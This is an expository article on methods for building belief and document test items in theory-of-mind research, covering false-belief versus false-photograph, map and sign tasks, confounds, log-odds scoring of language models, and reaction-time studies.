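# Designing belief and document test items that differ only in whether the source is an agent

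## Comparing beliefs with documents, and how a confound distorts the result

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested it with short stories in which a character has a mistaken belief. Later that decade, they added comparison stories in which a photograph, map, sign or written note is out of date and no character needs to be wrong about anything. If people handle the two kinds of story differently, they may have a special way of reasoning about minds. But the stories usually differ in other ways too, which could also explain the result. Researchers now give both kinds to language models, and the same problem applies.

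The source in such a story is whatever holds the content being asked about. An agent is a source that perceives, believes and acts, and in most stories it is a person. A document is any source that has content but no mind. A belief item is a short story or film with a question about what an agent believes, and a document item has a question about what a document says or shows. The test sentence is the sentence that asks this question. An item is true if the source's content matches how things now are in the story, and false if it doesn't.

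### The false-belief task and the false-photograph task

Wimmer and Perner published the false-belief task in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The child hearing the story is asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The child knows it is in the green cupboard, so they cannot reach the answer "blue" just by recalling where the chocolate is. The test needs a false belief because, if Maxi had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the chocolate without considering Maxi at all. *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, by Perner, Leekam and colleagues, gives the 1983 success rates as 15% of three-year-olds and 76% of four-year-olds.

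A wrong answer is hard to interpret, however. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test of theory of mind*, Bloom and German (2000) point out that, besides reasoning about a belief, the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. A child who fails may have had trouble with any of these. A control story should therefore make the same demands without involving a belief.

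Zaitchik-Samet's doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989), used a photograph for this purpose. The work appeared as a journal article in 1990 under the name Zaitchik. Each child first practised with a Polaroid camera, looking through the window, pressing the button and watching the picture develop. The child then watched puppet shows. In one, Bert takes Rubber Duckie out of her bathtub, puts her on the bed and photographs her. Ernie then puts her back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph, facing away from the child, and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The right answer is the bed. In the corresponding belief show, a boy named Walter leaves his marbles on his bed and goes to wash his hands. His mother then puts the marbles in the toybox.

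Photographs were no easier than beliefs. Three-year-olds answered 54% of belief items and 46% of photograph items correctly, and four-year-olds answered 89% and 67% correctly. Zaitchik-Samet then tested whether the plot alone was too hard for the children, using a cardboard tube with a rod across it. Pulling the rod let one toy drop to the bottom, while a toy inserted afterwards stayed at the top. This task also required children to keep track of two objects and a mechanism that had acted on only one of them, but it involved no representation. Three-year-olds scored 70% on the tube task, where chance was 25%, and 25% on a photograph task, where chance was 50%. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that mental representations may be hard "not because they're mental but because they're representations".

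### The two accounts

That conclusion belongs to one side of a dispute that Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015) set out in *Specialized mechanisms for theory of mind*. On the general account, people understand beliefs with the same capacity they use for maps, signs and notes, which is the ability to grasp that a representation refers to something and presents it as being a certain way. Two baseball cards may both picture Sandy Koufax, one in a Los Angeles uniform and the other in a Brooklyn one, just as two people may hold different beliefs about which team he played for. On the specialised account, at least one mechanism takes only social input, such as where someone is looking, and works out candidate mental states from it. A different system handles photographs and notes. Both systems use memory, attention and the ability to suppress a tempting answer.

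When belief items and document items are carefully matched, the specialised account predicts a dissociation, meaning a difference between them in accuracy, speed, brain response or a model's output. The general account predicts no difference, since both types of source should require the same reasoning. Experiments in which autistic children failed belief items but passed photograph items long seemed to support the specialised account. Critics object that an old photograph, unlike an outdated belief, is still a true record of the past.

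Neither prediction is as sharp as it looks, because an advantage for beliefs can be interpreted in several ways. In Zaitchik-Samet's second experiment, 26 four-year-olds scored 94% on belief items and 72% on photograph items, a statistically reliable difference. The theorists whose view was being tested had expected beliefs to be harder, because young children misunderstand minds, so this result counted against them. Cohen and colleagues, working with adults, treat an advantage for beliefs as the sign of a specialised mechanism. Zaitchik-Samet preferred a third explanation, that children may have to discover separately for each type of representation that it can conflict with reality, and that they get more practice with beliefs because mistakes about them matter more in daily life. That would produce a dissociation without a special mechanism.

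Equal average scores on belief and photograph items are also weaker evidence of a shared ability than they seem. Perner and colleagues wrote closely matched scripts in which a doll called Judy changes her dress after either a friend has seen her or a camera has photographed her. Of 66 children aged three and four, 56% passed the belief item and 45% the photograph item, close to the earlier findings. But different children often passed each item. Sixteen passed only the belief item and twelve only the photograph item, and the correlation between the two was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and colleagues note the reverse problem: scores on two tasks may correlate merely because both draw on memory and attention, which the specialised account allows. A dissociation is therefore more informative, provided that the items differ only in the source.

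### Giving the stories to a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. Researchers can stop a story just before the answer and read the probabilities of the two candidate words, so the model doesn't need to follow instructions or answer a question in full.

Many of these experiments use stories from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). The paper has 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. Each scenario has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the first character is present for the move, which location the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the test sentence refers to a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or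 only to an action ("goes to get the book from the"). Every passage mentions each location twice, so a model cannot succeed by choosing the more frequent word.

To compute the log-odds score, divide the probability the model gives the answer matching the source's content by the probability it gives the alternative, then take the log. Suppose John put a book in a box and did not see it moved to a basket. After "John thinks the book is in the", a model gives "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.10. In base 2, the score is log₂(0.40/0.10) = 2. A score of 0 means the model gives both answers the same probability, and each additional point doubles the odds in favour of the answer matching the source's content. The remaining probability, here 0.50, goes to other words and does not affect the score.

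In the true version, John watches the move, so the basket matches his belief, and the same two probabilities would give a score of −2. Published studies often keep one formula for all items and change the scoring rule. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compute log₂(p(start)/p(end)) for every item. They count a positive value as correct when the character's belief is false, and a value of zero or below as correct when it is true. The two conventions agree about which answers are right, but bias affects their scores differently, as the arithmetic below shows.

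Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the 192 passages through 41 models with public weights. In 14 of them, the log-odds shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right on 74.5% of passages and the average model on 56.4%. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. To put people on the same log-odds scale, Trott and colleagues took the log ratio of start to end answers for each passage. The sample did not include larger closed models, some of which had reached the top of such tests years earlier. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 scored 100% on belief stories that researchers had written to locate theory-of-mind areas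 in the human brain. When a model makes no mistakes, accuracy can't show a difference between belief and document items, but the log-odds score still can if the probabilities are available.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a model may pass by matching people's answers without matching the computation behind them. They compare it to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition, but this would not show that it recognises itself.

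Researchers have now tested models on document items too. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) used 16 stories about mental states and 16 about photographs and similar objects. People scored 87% on the first set and 86% on the second. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used new stories of both types, written by OpenAI's GPT-5. In one belief item, Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. Mia then moves them to a drawer, and the test sentence reads "Tom will first look for his keys in the". In a document item, a transit agency moves a bus departure an hour later while the old printed schedules are still in circulation, and the test sentence begins "On the printed schedule, Route 9 departs".

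The belief item and the document item differ in more than whether the source has a mind. The belief item has two people, keys that change place, and the answers "bowl" or "drawer", while the document item has no people, a bus that changes time, and the answers "earlier" or "later". A model could do better on either item because of any of these differences. Similar human scores on the 2023 stories do not show that the differences have no effect, since an advantage from one can offset a disadvantage from another.

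### Confounds

A confound is a property that varies along with the type of source and could itself cause or cancel a dissociation. Perner and colleagues found one in the picture task. In pilot work, children asked about a picture lying face down would glance at its back, look up at the real scene and describe that instead. In the experiment, 17 young children saw a drawing of a doll called Curly, who then changed the print on his tee shirt. When the experimenter let the children look where they liked, 53% correctly said what was on the shirt in the picture. When the experimenter pointed to the back of the drawing and made sure they looked at it, 94% did. Directing attention to the person with the false belief brought no such improvement. The picture items were therefore hard partly because children had to keep track of which scene the question was about, and a researcher comparing them with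 belief items would have attributed that difficulty to pictures being representations.

Language models can also take shortcuts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used items as short as "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is", and checked whether a model might be copying a colour or repeating the last one mentioned. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a small model scored 94% when the text contained one colour but only 28% when it contained two, where choosing between them at random would give 50%. If a study's belief items mentioned one value and its document items mentioned two, this model would show a large dissociation that had nothing to do with belief.

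### What the contrast D keeps and what it throws away

One common defence is to use true items as a baseline. If "thinks" is simply an easier word than "shows", it should be easier in true and false items alike, and subtraction should remove it. Let the contrast be

D = (agent false − agent true) − (document false − document true)

where each term is an average score for items of that type. D is the extra effect of falsity when the source is an agent.

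In this invented example, a model's log-odds scores without any bias are 2 on false items and 3 on true ones, whatever the source. The rows below add a bias, a real effect of the source being an agent, or both.

| Situation | Agent false | Agent true | Document false | Document true | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, no agent effect | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wording adds 0.5 to both agent items | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
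| Wording adds 1 to agent false items only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Real agent effect of 1 in false items only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The same real effect, with a bias of −1 in agent false items | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Real agent effect of 1 in both false and true items | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A wording bias cancels if it is the same size in true and false items, as in (2.5 − 3.5) − (2 − 3) = 0, but not if it is present only in the false items. Suppose every false-belief story contains the phrase "while she was away" and the document stories have nothing like it. If the phrase alone adds a point, D is 1, the same value as if the model handled false beliefs in a special way. A bias in the opposite direction, for example from longer and more complicated false-belief stories, can reduce a real effect of 1 to 0, so the model appears to have no agent effect.

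The general form makes the reason plain. Call the real agent effect r and the bias in the agent items b, and let each take its own value in false and true items. The document scores drop out, leaving

D = (r in false − r in true) + (b in false − b in true).

Nothing in the four averages separates the two brackets. Only the construction of the items can give grounds for setting the second to zero.

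The last row of the table shows that an agent effect disappears from D when it is equally large in true and false items. A researcher might be looking for such an effect, in which a model is more confident about what people believe than about what documents say, whether or not the content is out of date. The plain difference between the agent and document averages detects it, giving 1 for that row, but also gives 0.5 for the row in which only the wording differs.

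Whether a bias counts as equal in true and false items also depends on the scoring. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks", compared with "looks for", moved both people and models towards the start location. In a false item, the start location is what the agent believes, so the pull raises the log-odds score. In a true item, the start location is the alternative, so the same pull lowers the score. In the invented example, a pull of 0.5 makes both agent scores 2.5, and D becomes 1, twice the size of the pull. Scoring the log-odds of start against end would cancel this pull, but it would double any general preference for the agent's content, whether that came from the wording or from a real agent effect.

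In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, adults watched a film in which a woman puts a friend's purse in a drawer, writes a note saying where it is and leaves. An officemate then either moves the purse or leaves it alone. When the film stopped, the adults accepted or rejected a sentence about the woman's belief or about the note. Both kinds of sentence followed the same film, so differences in plot cannot explain the result.

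Experiment 1 used sentences of the form "The girl thinks the purse is in the right drawer" and "The note shows the purse is in the right drawer". Viewers took 2,123 milliseconds for false beliefs and 2,019 for true ones, a difference of 104. They took 2,397 for false notes and 2,078 for true ones, a difference of 319. D is the first difference minus the second, or −215 milliseconds, so falsity slowed people far less for beliefs than for notes. Experiment 2 tested other viewers with sentences that opened with "In her mind" or "In the note" and then named a drawer for the purse. The times were 2,111 (false) and 1,991 (true) for beliefs, and 2,243 (false) and 2,124 (true) for notes, so D is 1 millisecond. People were still about 132 milliseconds faster on beliefs than on notes, for both false and true items.

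Using D alone, one would find a clear dissociation in the first experiment and none in the second. Cohen and colleagues count both as evidence for specialisation because they also consider the overall advantage for beliefs. They tentatively suggest that the gap between true items was small in Experiment 1 because responses were nearing the fastest that people can manage. That is hard to reconcile with Experiment 2, where true beliefs and true notes differed by 133 milliseconds even though response speeds were almost the same as in Experiment 1. The change in wording or participants may explain the difference between the experiments.

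In Experiment 2, D is practically zero for speed but 5.8 percentage points for accuracy. People were right on 96.7% of false beliefs and 97.4% of true ones, and on 91.0% of false notes and 97.5% of true ones. Accuracy on both kinds of true item was within three points of perfect, which left little room for an advantage to appear there. An agent effect that was really the same for true and false items might therefore appear only in the false ones.

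The properties most likely to bias a comparison of beliefs with documents in this way are format, time, causal history, the reporting verb, word frequency, sentence structure and difficulty.

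## What must differ between an agent and a document, and what can be held fixed

Replacing a person with a document changes what the source can do, so two items can never differ only in the source's label. In the belief item of an invented warehouse story, a clerk called Priya sees a crate in bay 3 and goes to lunch, and a driver then moves it to bay 5. In the document item, a ledger lists the crate in bay 3, and the driver moves it before anyone amends the entry. A designer could remove Priya's name or her lunch, but not her ability to see, learn and act, because without it she would no longer be an agent.

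### Essential and incidental properties

A property is essential to agents if a source without it would no longer be an agent, and incidental if it only tends to accompany agents in stories. Priya's name is incidental, since "the clerk" can hold the same belief. The pronoun is also incidental because the writer can repeat the noun. The story doesn't need a second person, since a conveyor belt could move the crate. Priya doesn't need a goal either, because she can believe the crate is in bay 3 without wanting the crate.

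Perceiving, updating and acting on the content are harder to remove. If Priya had never seen or heard anything about the crate, she would have no belief about its location. If she stood in front of it in bay 5 and still believed it was in bay 3, readers would wonder what was wrong with her. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) describes mental representations as things inside a system that help to explain how it performs a task. Priya's belief can lead her to bay 3 directly, while the ledger entry can lead someone there only if they read it.

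These are abilities, and the agent need not use all of them in the story. A false-belief item requires Priya to miss the move, so her belief stays as fixed as the ledger entry. The difference is that she would have updated her belief if she had stayed. The two texts can therefore be almost identical even though their sources differ in all three essential properties.

Incidental properties can still affect the result. *A cue-based approach to 'theory of mind'* (German and Cohen, 2011) reviews a brain-imaging experiment that compared live films of social scenes with animations made from them. The movements were the same, but the animations produced only about half the increase in activity at the temporoparietal junction, a brain area that responds strongly when people reason about beliefs. Both versions showed agents, so the loss of visual detail alone probably weakened the response.

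The same review describes infants who looked longer when events contradicted an onlooker's belief about where an object was. The effect disappeared when a pile of boxes replaced the onlooker. That suggests an agent matters, but boxes also lack a face, a body and movement, so the comparison can't show which of these the infants relied on. A human body isn't always necessary, since adults can interpret moving triangles as having thoughts and feelings when the triangles appear to coax or tease each other, at least if an experimenter asks for an interpretation.

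Belief and document items also need not differ in whether they require people to represent a representation. Egeth and Kurzban (2009), in *Representing metarepresentations*, argue that the false-belief test requires this and the false-photograph test does not. If they are right, a difference in results between the tests might reflect this extra demand. But a question about a misleading map could make the same demand, so a designer can hold it fixed by choosing a different document.

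### Cameras, borrowed words and unread ledgers

Suppose a camera above the bays takes a picture every minute and displays the latest one. It registers the scene, and its picture changes when the scene does, so it perceives and updates in a limited sense. It is still a document, because nothing it does depends on what the picture shows. To create a false item, the writer must switch the camera off before the driver arrives, just as the writer must have Priya leave. The camera matches Priya better than the ledger does, because the ledger would be wrong even if it lay open beside the crate.

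The classification becomes doubtful if the camera is connected to a robot arm that fetches crates from wherever the last picture showed them, because the content now guides action within a single system, as a belief does. Some readers would say the robot thinks the crate is in bay 3. A comparison of agents with documents is easier to interpret if it leaves this robot out or treats it as an intermediate case.

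A test item can also include a person when the content it asks about is not a belief. Omar watches the driver move the crate, then reads the old ledger entry aloud to a caller. The entry lists the crate in bay 3, but Omar believes it is in bay 5. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, most theorists agree that lying requires asserting something one disbelieves, so the ordinary idea of a lie separates what people say from what they think. Omar may only be reading, without asserting anything. A question about what he read out is therefore a document question, although the story contains a person, a voice and a name. Comparing it with a question about what Omar thinks would hold all three fixed, though the reporting verb would change.

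A ledger locked in a cupboard, where no one will read it, is still wrong if it lists the crate in bay 3 when the crate is in bay 5. Cohen and German (2010), in *A reaction time advantage for calculating beliefs over public representations*, argue that an outdated map or sign is false only because people are supposed to believe what it says. On that view, a document item also depends on belief. But while people had to establish what the words in the ledger mean, no one has to read this entry for it to be wrong.

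Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, propose that a belief or photograph is misleading only if its content would cause a search error. By this definition, the unread ledger is false but not misleading, and so is Priya's belief if she never needs the crate again. A designer should match the belief and document items on whether they are misleading, because a document that is about to mislead someone may also prompt the reader to think about that person's future belief.

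### Matching until no agent is left

If a designer removes too many differences between the items, the agent item may become a second document item. For example, both warehouse items could use the frame "The last information that ___ received placed the crate in bay 3. The crate is now in bay 5. According to ___, the crate is in bay", with either "Priya" or "the database" in the blanks. A reader could answer both items by repeating the location in the first sentence, without considering that Priya sees things or acts on what she believes. Equal scores would show that this rule works for both sources, but would provide little evidence about how people understand minds.

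Even a picture of a person may not prompt reasoning about beliefs. In an experiment that German and Cohen discuss, people watched simple animations of stick figures. The right temporoparietal junction responded when they had to reason about a figure's mental state, but activity there fell below baseline when they applied an arbitrary rule about the figure's position to the same animations. The picture of a person therefore did not guarantee a response, although German and Cohen point out that the rule may have drawn attention away from the relevant events and that no one watched the animations without a task.

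Making the document more like an agent carries the opposite risk. Cohen's 2012 dissertation distinguishes the inputs a mental mechanism is designed to process from those it can process. A mechanism designed for beliefs might also process maps, signs and notes because they resemble beliefs closely enough to activate it. Giving a ledger a name, a goal and a talking screen would increase the resemblance, which might shrink the dissociation even though the mechanism is specialised for minds.

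Evidence from brain injury is hard to interpret for this reason. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit* compared patients' performance on false-belief tasks and a closely matched false-photograph task. Patients could do either both or neither, and some of those who failed both did well on control tasks with the same demands on memory and attention. Both tasks may depend on a shared ability to reason about representations, but Cohen and German note that damage to a belief mechanism that also processes photographs would have the same effect. They add that the patients' injuries were on the left side of the brain, whereas imaging studies find the more selective response to beliefs on the right.

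Matching the items should not hide the essential properties of an agent. A belief item should mention something Priya sees and something she might do, even if the ledger has no exact counterpart. Any remaining dissociation then reflects the combination of perceiving, updating and acting. To find out which one matters, a researcher would need sources that have some of these properties but not others, such as the self-updating camera.

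### True or false, or more or less accurate

An agent and a document may also hold their content in different forms, which Cohen and colleagues call the content problem. Both the general and the specialised accounts of theory of mind take beliefs to have propositional content, the kind that a sentence expresses and that can be true or false. Philosophers usually describe pictures as more or less accurate rather than true or false. For example, a sketch of an office may put the desk too close to the window but still show the purse in the correct drawer.

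This could produce a dissociation without any special mechanism for minds. If people judge content most easily in sentence-like form, they may first have to convert a picture into a statement such as "the purse is in the left drawer". Beliefs are propositional and would not need this step, so people would judge them faster. A researcher might then wrongly attribute the difference to beliefs being mental.

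Philosophers disagree about whether the difference is real. In *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, Crane argues that a representation can be accurate or inaccurate without having true-or-false content. His main subject is perception, but he and Mark Sainsbury make a similar argument about pictures. Any sentence can be negated to reverse its truth value, as when "The purse is in the drawer" becomes "The purse is not in the drawer". No standard operation does this to a picture. A drawing of an empty drawer is another picture, which can be accurate or inaccurate about other things.

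*Pictures Have Propositional Content* replies that a limit on what pictures can express doesn't show that their content isn't propositional. A picture may express a long list of propositions joined by "and", and be more accurate the more of them are true. Or it may express several propositions that don't combine into one. The paper compares this with a sentence that correctly calls Barack Obama the 44th US president but wrongly calls him a former governor of Illinois. People hesitate to call such a sentence simply false, just as they hesitate to call a picture false when only one corner of it is wrong.

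Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a story with two drawers, because the test sentence concerns a single fact, and even a badly proportioned map is either right or wrong about the drawer. Documents may still differ in how much work it takes to extract that fact. The usual documents compare as follows.

| Document | What carries the content | Accurate by degrees, or true or false? |
|---|---|---|
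| Photograph | A visible likeness of the scene | By degrees, though one detail can be right or wrong |
| Map | Positions that correspond to places | By degrees, though one marked place can be right or wrong |
| Arrow | The direction in which it points | Right or wrong when there are only two places to indicate |
| Sign | Words, a picture or an arrow | Depends on which of these it uses |
| Written note | A sentence | True or false |

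Cohen and German also point out that turning a map leaves its content unchanged, while turning an arrow can make it point to the right drawer instead of the left. A note is the closest match to a belief in the form of its content. It can also express negation, so a writer can pair "Priya thinks the crate is not in bay 3" with a note reading "The crate is not in bay 3", which would be difficult to do with a photograph.

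Ordinary readers may not draw the philosophers' distinction. Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023), in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication with words and pictures. Their answers indicated that the everyday word "lie" covers pictures too. An essay from Oxford University Press (2019) argues that *The Mirror* lied to its readers by publishing an edited photograph of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed.

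However, Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* that people can make false assertions with accurate, unedited pictures, so the truth of an assertion can differ from the accuracy of the picture used to make it. We also can't tell from judgments about lying whether people need extra time to extract a fact from a picture. Cohen and colleagues treat that as a psychological question that doesn't depend on what philosophers decide about pictures.

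### One film with two test sentences

Cohen and German measured the time directly. Twenty-seven undergraduates watched films with the same plot as in Cohen and colleagues' note experiments, except that the woman draws her friend a map instead of writing a note. The same film could be followed by a test sentence about a belief, such as "She thinks that the purse is in the right drawer", or about the map, such as "The map shows that the purse is in the right drawer". The viewer pressed a key to answer yes or no.

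Viewers were told to track the object, but were not told to track the belief or the map. Of the 44 trials, 12 used filler sentences on other matters, which made the questions harder to predict. After each film, viewers also had to indicate where the object really was.

Participants answered false-belief sentences in 2,197 milliseconds on average and false-map sentences in 2,429, a gap of 232 milliseconds. For true beliefs and true maps, the gap was only 75 milliseconds. Error rates were 3% to 6% and did not differ reliably.

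However, the belief sentences were three characters shorter. Cohen and German therefore used all the trials, including fillers, to estimate how response time depended on sentence length. They then calculated how much faster or slower each response was than expected for a sentence of that length. The table gives both the raw and corrected times, along with the results of a second experiment that replaced the map with an arrow. A negative corrected time means that people responded faster than expected. As before, D is the extra effect of falsity for the agent, here calculated from the unrounded means.

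| Milliseconds | False belief | False document | True belief | True document | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, as measured | 2,197 | 2,429 | 2,148 | 2,224 | −157 |
| Map, corrected for length | −40 | 161 | −88 | −44 | −157 |
| Arrow, as measured | 2,302 | 2,485 | 2,167 | 2,371 | 22 |
| Arrow, corrected for length | −25 | 157 | −160 | 45 | 22 |

In the map experiment, the correction removed about 31 milliseconds from the gap in both false and true items. The gap for false items remained large at 201 milliseconds, while the gap for true items fell to 44, too small to distinguish from chance. D did not change, because the length difference was the same in true and false items. The correction may have removed too much, because belief sentences were both shorter and faster, and part of a real belief advantage could have been counted as an effect of length.

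The second experiment, with 25 other undergraduates, matched the sentences for number of words and characters. Going by the published examples, Cohen and German did this by dropping "that" from the arrow sentence ("The arrow shows the purse is in the right drawer"), which introduced a small difference in grammar. People were again faster on beliefs, by about 182 milliseconds for false items and 204 for true ones. They also made fewer errors on beliefs, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

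The two experiments gave similar results for false items but different results for true ones. Cohen and German speculate that a true map is easy because it copies the layout of the world, whereas an arrow gains nothing similar from being true. This explanation fits poorly with the idea that pictures need conversion into sentence-like form, because conversion should slow people down on true maps as well, and should take longer for a map than for an arrow. Yet people responded almost as fast to true maps as to true beliefs, and more slowly to true arrows.

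Cohen and German considered a related explanation based on format. People can think about Priya's belief without asking whether it is a picture or a sentence in her head, but they may have to consider how a map or arrow conveys its content. If so, they should judge simpler documents faster, and arrows seem simpler than maps. But people took 2,485 milliseconds to judge false arrows and 2,429 to judge false maps, which was not a reliable difference. Different people did the two experiments and their speeds varied widely, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit for arrows. Later experiments by the same group also found an advantage for beliefs over written notes, which makes picture-like content less likely to explain the whole belief advantage.

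### Replacing the test sentence with an icon

Every trial in those experiments still required reading, and "thinks" may be easier to process than "shows" when the content is false. In a 2019 experiment by Samuel and colleagues, people judged beliefs faster than photographs while holding numbers or a pattern in memory, but the memory task might have interfered more with the questions about photographs, which were less familiar. To avoid both problems, Samuel and colleagues ran four new experiments with no memory task and no test sentences.

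The 136 participants watched 16-second films in which a woman hides a gift in one of two drawers, photographs it with her phone and leaves. A man then takes the gift out and either puts it back or moves it to the other drawer. One second after the film ends, an icon appears. An icon of a woman means "press the key for the drawer where she believes the gift is", and an icon of a camera means "press the key for the drawer the photo will show". For other icons, participants indicate the gift's real location or the empty drawer.

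Participants responded faster to false beliefs than to outdated photographs by 66, 2, 78 and 103 milliseconds in the four experiments, but only the last two differences were statistically reliable. Across all four, the average advantage was 63 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 23 to 103). Samuel and colleagues had predicted, based on the weak results of the first three experiments, that this combined analysis would show no difference.

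The effect is small, at 0.27 standard deviations of the difference between conditions, compared with 0.86 for false maps and 0.47 for false arrows in the 2010 experiments. The advantage shrank in milliseconds partly because people responded faster overall, taking only about 1,100 milliseconds for a photograph. As a share of the time for the document, it fell from about 10% for maps and 7% for arrows to 6% for photographs. Removing the sentences may have reduced the advantage, but the comparison can't establish that because the experiments also used different documents and different people.

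On true items, people responded no faster to beliefs (936 milliseconds) than to photographs (931). Samuel and colleagues infer that people did not simply recognise the woman icon faster than the camera icon, because that should have helped on true items too. But they accept that people may already have been responding about as fast as they could on true items, which would hide any benefit of practice with beliefs. The same limit would hide any benefit from the icon. In the fourth experiment, they added a thought bubble to the woman icon to make its meaning as specific as the camera's, and the advantage for false beliefs remained.

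Samuel and colleagues conclude that either a specialised mechanism or greater practice in thinking about beliefs could explain the 63-millisecond difference. Their use of photographs as the documents raises another doubt, because critics deny that an old photograph is false in the way an outdated belief is.

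## Time: a photograph shows the past, a belief is about the present

Suppose a camera in the warehouse photographs the crate in bay 3 at noon, and the driver moves the crate to bay 5 at one o'clock. The photograph still accurately records where the crate was at noon. Priya also saw the crate at noon, but she wrongly believes it is in bay 3 now. Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, based an objection to the false-photograph task on this difference.

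### The objection

The argument runs as follows.

1. A photograph is of the moment when someone took it. Later events can't make it inaccurate about that moment.
2. A belief about where something is concerns the present, so it becomes false when the thing moves.
3. To answer the belief question, people must therefore weigh two conflicting claims about the present. To answer the photograph question, they need only recall the earlier scene.
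4. If people do worse on belief items, the reason may be this conflict and have nothing to do with minds.

English grammar fits the objection. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, point out that we can ask where an ice cream van is in Julia's photo, but not where it is in Julia's belief. When Perner and colleagues asked children aged three and four a similar question, "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's tee shirt?", 8% of answers were correct, compared with 53% for the usual question about what Mary thinks. For photographs, the wording made less difference, with 56% correct for "in the photo" and 47% for "what does the photo show". Perner and colleagues conclude that children don't think of beliefs as pictures in the head, though the children may just have found the question odd.

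Content can be about the past or the present whether or not its source has a mind. For example, Priya can have a belief about how things were at noon, and a sign can describe how things are now.

| Source and content | At noon, with the crate in bay 3 | After the move to bay 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Priya thinks the crate is in bay 3 | True | False |
| Priya thinks the crate was in bay 3 at noon | True | True |
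| A photograph from noon shows the crate in bay 3 | Accurate | Accurate |
| A sign reads "The crate is in bay 3" | True | False |

Most experiments have compared a belief about the present with a photograph, which shows the past, so the two items differ in both time and type of source. The sign better matches Priya's belief about now, and the photograph better matches her belief about noon.

### The autism findings and executive function

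The objection matters most for research on autism. Leekam and Perner found that autistic children failed belief items but passed photograph items. Leslie and Thaiss (1992) also found very poor performance on beliefs, but scores at or near ceiling on comparable pictorial tasks. Many researchers concluded that autism impairs a mechanism specialised for minds. If Leekam and Perner's objection is right, the children may instead have trouble with any source that is wrong about the present, and photograph items would not reveal this trouble.

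A study by Sabbagh, Moses and Shiverick (2006) fits this reading. They measured preschoolers' executive function, which includes holding information in mind and suppressing a tempting response. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Nonspecificity and theory of mind*, report that these scores correlated with performance on false-belief and false-sign tasks, but not on photograph tasks. Fizke (2014) quotes the explanation that children need executive function only for representations that are supposed to reflect a true state of affairs.

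Other findings are harder to reconcile with the objection. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, describe an experiment by Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999) in which the experimenter photographed an empty scene and then added an object to it. Autistic children did no better on this item than on a belief item, although they did better on a standard photograph item. The photograph of the empty scene was just as true a record of the past, so its truth can't have been what made the standard item easy. Russell and colleagues thought the new item was harder because a photograph of nothing is easy to overlook when there is an object in front of the child that is hard to ignore. On this view the original dissociation still comes from executive demands, so it doesn't support a specialised mechanism either.

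Cohen and colleagues defend the specialised account by citing experiments in which autistic children failed belief items but passed items about maps, drawings and models. The maps are the best evidence against the objection about time, because a map is about the present and can be wrong about it. A drawing made before a change records the past, just as a photograph does. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* (1995) tested whether autistic participants understood that a model or photograph stands for something else, and they could pass without any model being wrong.

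### Using signs in place of photographs

To avoid the problem, researchers replaced the photograph with a signpost that still points to an object's old location. In a study by Parkin that Perner and colleagues describe, young children could use a sign to find an object when they didn't know where it was. When they knew the sign was wrong, the younger ones said it showed the object's real location. The children's scores on the sign task correlated strongly with their scores on false-belief tasks. Children can see a sign, so the invisibility of beliefs is probably not what makes false beliefs hard for them.

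Training studies also suggest that signs are closer to beliefs than photographs are. According to Iao and Leekam, a 1998 study by Slaughter found that training on false beliefs did not carry over to photographs, or the reverse. In *Further Evidence for Nonspecificity of Theory of Mind in Preschoolers*, Iao, Leekam and colleagues (2011) found some transfer between beliefs and signs.

Iao and Leekam then built a task that needed almost no language. An electric signpost turns automatically to point at whichever of two boxes holds a block. A woman plugs it in behind a screen and places the boxes on either side, and the child hears the sign turn. She then unplugs it, swaps the boxes and briefly removes the screen. The sign now points to the wrong box, so the child has to choose the other one. Iao and Leekam compared this task with belief and photograph tasks that Apperly and colleagues had designed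 around the same two boxes.

Forty children aged three to six did about equally well on all three tasks. The correlations between tasks follow, first controlling for verbal ability and then also for scores on the remaining task.

| Pair of tasks | Allowing for verbal ability | Allowing for the remaining task too |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and sign | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.61 | 0.26 |
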